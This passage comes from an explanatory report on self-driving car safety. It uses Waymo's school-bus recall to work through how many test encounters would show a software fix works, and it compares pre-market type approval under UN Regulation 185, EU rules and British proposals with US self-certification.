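Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once per 10,000 miles, passes it illegally 2 percent of the time, and injures a child in one of every 10,000 illegal passes (all invented figures). In 271.3 million miles, the fleet would meet about 27,000 stopped buses and pass 543 of them illegally, but the expected number of injured children would be 0.05. Even if one illegal pass in 100 injured a child, that would add only about five injury crashes to the 183, and the reduction compared with human drivers would still round to 82 percent.

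The absence of collisions is also weak evidence that the passes are harmless. Even if none of the 25 violations that Reuters counted led to a collision, the chance of a collision per pass could be as high as 11 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Waymo's pre-launch tests would probably not have caught the fault either. They cover surprising actions by other road users, and a school bus stopping and extending its stop arm is not surprising. They also count collisions, not traffic violations. Kusano and colleagues leave other kinds of failure to Waymo's other methods, such as hazard analysis and replaying recorded drives with new software.

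Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and five of them passed the one in Austin that morning. Waymo's safety board looked at human rates before it decided on the recall. If robotaxis pass buses less often than people do, replacing human drivers with robotaxis would still protect children on balance. But matching human drivers is a low standard for a known fault, because a company can correct every car in its fleet at once, which no school district can do with human drivers.

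Waymo's cars had similar failures on freeways, which its crash comparison leaves out. California barred the cars from freeways in November 2026 after three drove into closed construction zones near Burlingame and another tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over their handling of closed lanes and police hand signals.

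### How many buses would show that a fix works

The right unit for testing the fix is the encounter with a stopped bus. If a car stays stopped in N independent encounters, the rule of three puts the chance of a violation below about 3/N, with 95 percent confidence. If there are one or two violations, the 3 becomes 4.7 or 6.3. The number of encounters needed is therefore:

| Violation rate to rule out | No violations | One violation | Two violations |
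|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

In 2025 the fleet drove about two million miles a week. At one encounter per 10,000 miles, the invented figure used above, that would be 200 encounters a week during term. Waymo could rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 after 15 term weeks without a failure, but ruling out 1 in 10,000 would take 150, or about four school years.

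Every encounter with a stopped school bus has to be checked, and citations are a poor substitute because they miss violations. The first known violation in September 2025 led to no citation. If only one violation in four leads to a citation, 3,000 encounters without one rule out a violation rate of 1 in 250, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 12,000. Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March also covers the summer, when few school buses were running. Recordings from the cars or from cameras on the buses would give a better count.

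The encounters also have to vary. Repeated stops for the same bus at the same corner every morning add little evidence after the first week, and the car in Atlanta came from a side street, so it saw the bus from a different angle. Waymo could stage rare layouts on a test track with a real bus and report the results for each layout separately.

The test has to include remote assistants. If the car asks for help in half of its encounters, and an assistant wrongly clears it to go once in 500 requests, the violation rate is 1 in 1,000 encounters even if the software makes no mistakes. Waymo could lower that rate by keeping the car stopped until the software and the assistant agree that it can go, though the car would sometimes wait unnecessarily.

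After each software release, earlier encounters with stopped school buses may no longer show how Waymo's cars will behave. Waymo could replay recorded encounters thousands of times before an update reaches the road, which can catch a car that starts to move when it should stay stopped. It would have to replay them after any change to the prediction software, not only after changes to the code for school buses.

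## What approval rules require: the UN regulation on automated driving and its alternatives

NHTSA opened its query into Waymo's school-bus failures when thousands of Waymo's cars were already on the road. Europe and Japan use type approval, which means an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. In June 2026 a United Nations body adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems.

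### Adopted, but not yet in force

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two parallel texts because its members belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country can write into its own law, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

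No country was applying Regulation 185 in early December 2026. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted on it and approved it unanimously, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. But a United Nations notice (2026) gives governments six months from 30 July to object. If more than a fifth of the parties (at least 13) object, the regulation fails. Otherwise it enters into force at the end of January 2027, except in countries that object or opt out.

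The European Union, Japan and South Korea will probably apply the UN regulation on automated driving. An older regulation on automated lane keeping, No. 157, has 57 parties, according to the United Nations.

### What the manufacturer has to show, and to whom

A manufacturer must first show that it has a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding, assessing and correcting hazards throughout the vehicle's life. It must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer must justify its test methods. After launch, it must monitor the cars and report significant safety events.

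Under Regulation 185, a national type-approval authority reviews all this. It audits the company's analysis of traffic scenarios and can run its own tests to confirm the results. Under the 1998 agreement, who does the review depends on each country's system.

The Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the texts rely more on these duties than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). This helps with rare events because an auditor can ask about anything, whereas a company can tune its software to a published list of tests. But approval then depends on how thoroughly the auditor investigates, and the manufacturer supplies most of the evidence.

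Reporting after launch also leaves room for judgement. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes guidance proposed by the engineering society SAE, under which a performance problem counts as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports that conclusion. If a car illegally passes one in a thousand stopped school buses but has never hit a child, the problem might not count as an unreasonable risk.

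### The clauses on rare situations

Regulation 185 requires the manufacturer's scenarios to cover "reasonably foreseeable" conditions. An annex lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that neither UN text sets a single performance figure that every car must reach.

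The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and these do contain numbers:

| Situation | What the rules require | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All driving in the operational design domain (ODD) | Manufacturer sets a limit on the remaining risk | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, as an indication |
| Critical situations in general | Handle all that are reasonably foreseeable | None |
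| Sudden obstacle, such as lost cargo | Detect it, then brake or steer | None |
| Vehicle or cyclist cutting in, travelling the same way | Avoid a collision above a set time to collision | 0.48 to 1.64 s for speed differences of 10 to 60 km/h |
| Pedestrian or cyclist crossing in plain view | Avoid a collision at up to 60 km/h | Pedestrian up to 5 km/h, cyclist up to 15 km/h |
| Pedestrian or cyclist crossing from behind an obstruction | Reduce the speed of impact | By at least 20 km/h |
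| After a crash | Aim to stop safely, resume only after a check | None |
| Remote assistance | Include its failures in the scenarios | None |
| New traffic situations during the vehicle's life | Have a process for managing them | None |

A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour as a figure that "could be considered", but a manufacturer may use another measure. At an average of 25 mph, this equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the American rate of 1.09. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that it meets this figure. The EU allows only 1,500 registrations of each type per year, and 1,500 cars running day and night would take 2.3 years to drive that many hours. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the cap only for automated valet parking. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC)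 wanted manufacturers to set limits stricter than recent accident rates for the same service or area, because automated driving is supposed to improve on those rates.

The numerical requirements in the cut-in and crossing clauses don't cover a cyclist riding head-on towards the car. The cut-in clause covers cyclists travelling in the same direction as the car, and the crossing clause covers those who ride across its path. Wrong-way riding is foreseeable, so the manufacturer would have to include it, but would choose the speeds and distances itself. The valet-parking rules do include a test with an object moving towards the car against the direction of travel, but they apply in car parks, at no more than 30 km/h.

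The Tempe crash also falls outside the crossing clause, because Uber's car was travelling at 71 km/h. The general duty to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions would still have applied.

The clause on crashes might not have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. It requires the car to aim for a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which ends with the car stopped in the safest possible place, and Cruise's car dragged the person while trying to pull over. The clause also requires a check that the vehicle is in a safe state to operate before it resumes normal operation, but doesn't mention looking for a person underneath.

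### Arguing about what nobody has thought of

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as a detector that overlooks an unusual object. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", to which the European carmakers' research association EUCAR (2022) also gives a chapter in its code of practice. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas:

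| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car yields at a crosswalk, as tests confirm | Engineers know that the car mishandles people crossing mid-block |
| Unknown | The car would cope with a situation nobody has considered | A software release makes the car pass school buses, and nobody has noticed |

Engineers reduce the number of situations known to be unsafe by redesigning the system or by keeping the car out of them. They reduce the number of unknown unsafe situations by searching for them through hazard analysis, varied simulations and long drives. Some will always remain undiscovered, so the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is within a limit. ISO 21448 lets the developer set that limit.

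UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case as a whole. Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists the topics and common mistakes that a safety case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it prescribes no road test or pass mark. It also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements tied to particular claims. If a company claims in its safety case that its car stays stopped for school buses, it counts the times the car doesn't, and a high count shows that the claim is false.

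To estimate how much is still unknown, a developer can look at how many kinds of surprise have turned up exactly once. This is the idea behind the Good–Turing estimate in statistics. If a fleet drives M miles and meets n₁ kinds of surprise exactly once, then:

rate of surprises of a kind not yet seen ≈ n₁/M

In Koopman's two imaginary cases, a fleet meets about a thousand surprises in a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the fleet meets each about ten times and almost none only once, so the estimated rate of new kinds is close to zero. If there are 100,000 kinds, about 990 turn up exactly once, and the fleet can expect to meet a new kind every 1.01 million miles. The estimate doesn't require a list of the hazards the fleet hasn't met, but it assumes that the company notices each surprise, sorts it into the right kind and keeps driving in similar conditions.

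To connect surprises to deaths, suppose the developer adopts the EU's indicative limit and reserves a tenth of it for unknown hazards (an invented share). The reserved tenth allows 0.04 deaths per 100 million miles. With a new surprise every 1.01 million miles, no more than about one surprise in 2,500 may be fatal. Even a billion miles is too few to show this, because it would produce about a thousand surprises, and a thousand without a death show only that the figure is below one in 333.

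The developer therefore needs evidence that the car can handle surprises in general. An independent tester could invent hazards, keep them secret from the engineers and stage them on a track or in simulation. About 7,500 such tests without a fatal outcome would support the claim, if the hazards resembled the surprises on real roads. That condition is the weakest part of the argument, because testers also fail to think of some hazards. A certified radius for the trajectory predictor would help with small tracking errors but not with a hazard that is new to the system.

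Restricting the operational design domain (ODD) makes approval easier to justify. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British engineering company, argues that tests in Greenwich and Coventry should not justify approval for a route in Milton Keynes, because roads vary too much for "go-anywhere" approvals. Companies could also share what they find. In September 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles set up a task force on exchanging scenario information, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

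### The competent and careful driver

Regulation 185 requires an ADS to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". Under proposed guidance, this is a general concept and each manufacturer explains how it applies the comparison, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. No method is presumed better than another. One company could use a model of a driver's reactions, as Waymo does with NIEON, and another could use a list of good driving behaviours, so two approved cars may have met quite different standards.

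UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, is more exact. One of its driver models defines which cut-ins a skilled human could handle. The model driver notices a cut-in when the other car strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

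Suppose the car is 20 km/h (5.56 metres per second) faster than the one cutting in, which holds its speed:

| Stage | Time (s) | Gap used up (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the danger | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Starting to brake | 0.75 | 4.2 |
| Braking until the speeds match | 1.03 | 3.6 |
| Total | 2.18 | 10.0 |

If the gap is more than 10 metres when the other car begins to stray, the model driver avoids the crash. The regulation then treats the crash as preventable, and the automated system has to avoid it. With a smaller gap, the crash counts as unpreventable, and the system only has to reduce the harm.

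The EU's cut-in rule for fully automated vehicles uses a machine's reaction time instead. The car has to avoid a collision if the time to collision, measured when the other vehicle is 30 centimetres into the lane, is more than:

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the difference in speed, β is the braking limit of 6 m/s², ρ is a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and τ is the 0.3 seconds that braking takes to build up. When v is 20 km/h, the result is 0.71 seconds, or a gap of 4 metres. In an invented example, the other car starts 0.8 metres from the lane line and moves sideways at 1 metre per second. It reaches that point about 0.7 seconds after the model driver first notices it. The model driver would need a gap of about 6 metres by then, so the EU rule is stricter.

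Both calculations begin when the other vehicle is already moving over. A careful human might have slowed earlier on seeing a car stuck behind a lorry, but the model doesn't account for that. Koopman's criticism of Cruise and Waymo was about this kind of caution, which a boundary based on reaction time can't measure.

The model also includes no cyclists or pedestrians. Regulation 157 applies to roads that ban both and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic, according to the copy published by MarkLines. The regulation has a separate requirement for a pedestrian who crosses anyway. The 0.375-metre threshold describes a car wandering in its lane, and a cyclist may move farther than that to avoid a drain cover. The EU applies its formula to cyclists who cut in, but the formula assumes that the danger ends once the speeds match. Even if the car brakes to a standstill, a wrong-way cyclist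 will still be approaching.

### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves the design first. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but include no test of how well an ADS drives. Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for such systems was in force. If NHTSA later finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, it can demand a recall.

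In 2026 NHTSA examined Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals. Many vehicle standards assume a human driver at the controls, which makes them difficult to apply to cars like this. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes the agency's review of 81 standards to see how they apply to unusual designs. But a car can meet every equipment standard and still misjudge a cyclist.

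The global regulation could change this. Each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start adopting it or explain in writing why it can't, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). So far, NHTSA has begun work on voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. It is taking comments until July 2027.

States fill part of the gap. California, for example, requires permits for driverless cars, and it used its permit authority to stop Cruise in 2023 and to take Waymo off the freeways in 2026.

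### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to have, in addition to type approval, authorisation from the transport secretary, who must first decide that it can drive itself safely and legally. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) proposes ten principles for that decision, such as responding to hazards proactively and interacting safely with vulnerable road users. The principles were still a draft for consultation in June 2026.

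None of the ten sets a numerical target. The department argues that British trials will be too small to show statistically whether a car meets one, and that crash figures arrive too late to help with the first authorisation. It prefers behaviours that an examiner can assess, and two government agencies have adapted the framework for human driving tests. An examiner can judge lane changes this way in an afternoon, but is unlikely to see a truly rare event in that time.

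Two of the principles would make safety claims harder to justify. The first is that developers should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue for the same protection, because a fleet can reduce total harm while shifting some of it onto a group such as cyclists. The second is that self-driving cars should be compared with British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. The department cites Waymo's road record as encouraging, but that record would not meet this requirement, because its benchmark includes every kind of driver in the American areas where Waymo's cars operate.

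China also requires approval before sale. In December 2025 its industry ministry issued the first permits for cars that can drive themselves under limited conditions, restricted to designated roads in Beijing and Chongqing. China helped lead the work on the global regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that China's corresponding regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions.

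### Checking before or after

The best argument for prior approval is that some failures could have been found before anyone was hurt. Uber had no safety division and no formal safety plan when it tested in Tempe, and an auditor reviewing its safety management would have discovered this quickly. An authority could also have asked how the software handled people crossing mid-block, or required Cruise to stage collisions with a dummy. These checks don't require millions of miles of driving. Prior approval also makes the company produce its evidence while it still has a strong reason to cooperate.

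Supporters of self-certification can reply that no authority can verify a very low crash rate in advance, because only a large fleet produces enough data. Waymo built its record of 82 percent fewer injury crashes under the American system. Under the EU's cap on registrations, it would have gathered miles more slowly, and would have missed the chance to prevent any injuries that its larger fleet avoided. The British department similarly argues against setting its standard above the careful and competent driver because doing so would delay the safety benefits.

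Waymo's success is a selective example, since Uber and Cruise operated under the same federal system. The argument is still sound for hazards that can be found only by driving many miles, but there is little reason to wait for a recall when an auditor could find the hazard by reviewing documents or a tester could stage it.

Software updates are a problem for both systems. Waymo's school-bus fault came from an update, so a one-off approval would have missed it too. But a type-approval authority could require the company, from the start, to replay recorded encounters before every release that changes the car's prediction or planning software. NHTSA, by contrast, began asking questions only after the fault had appeared on the road.
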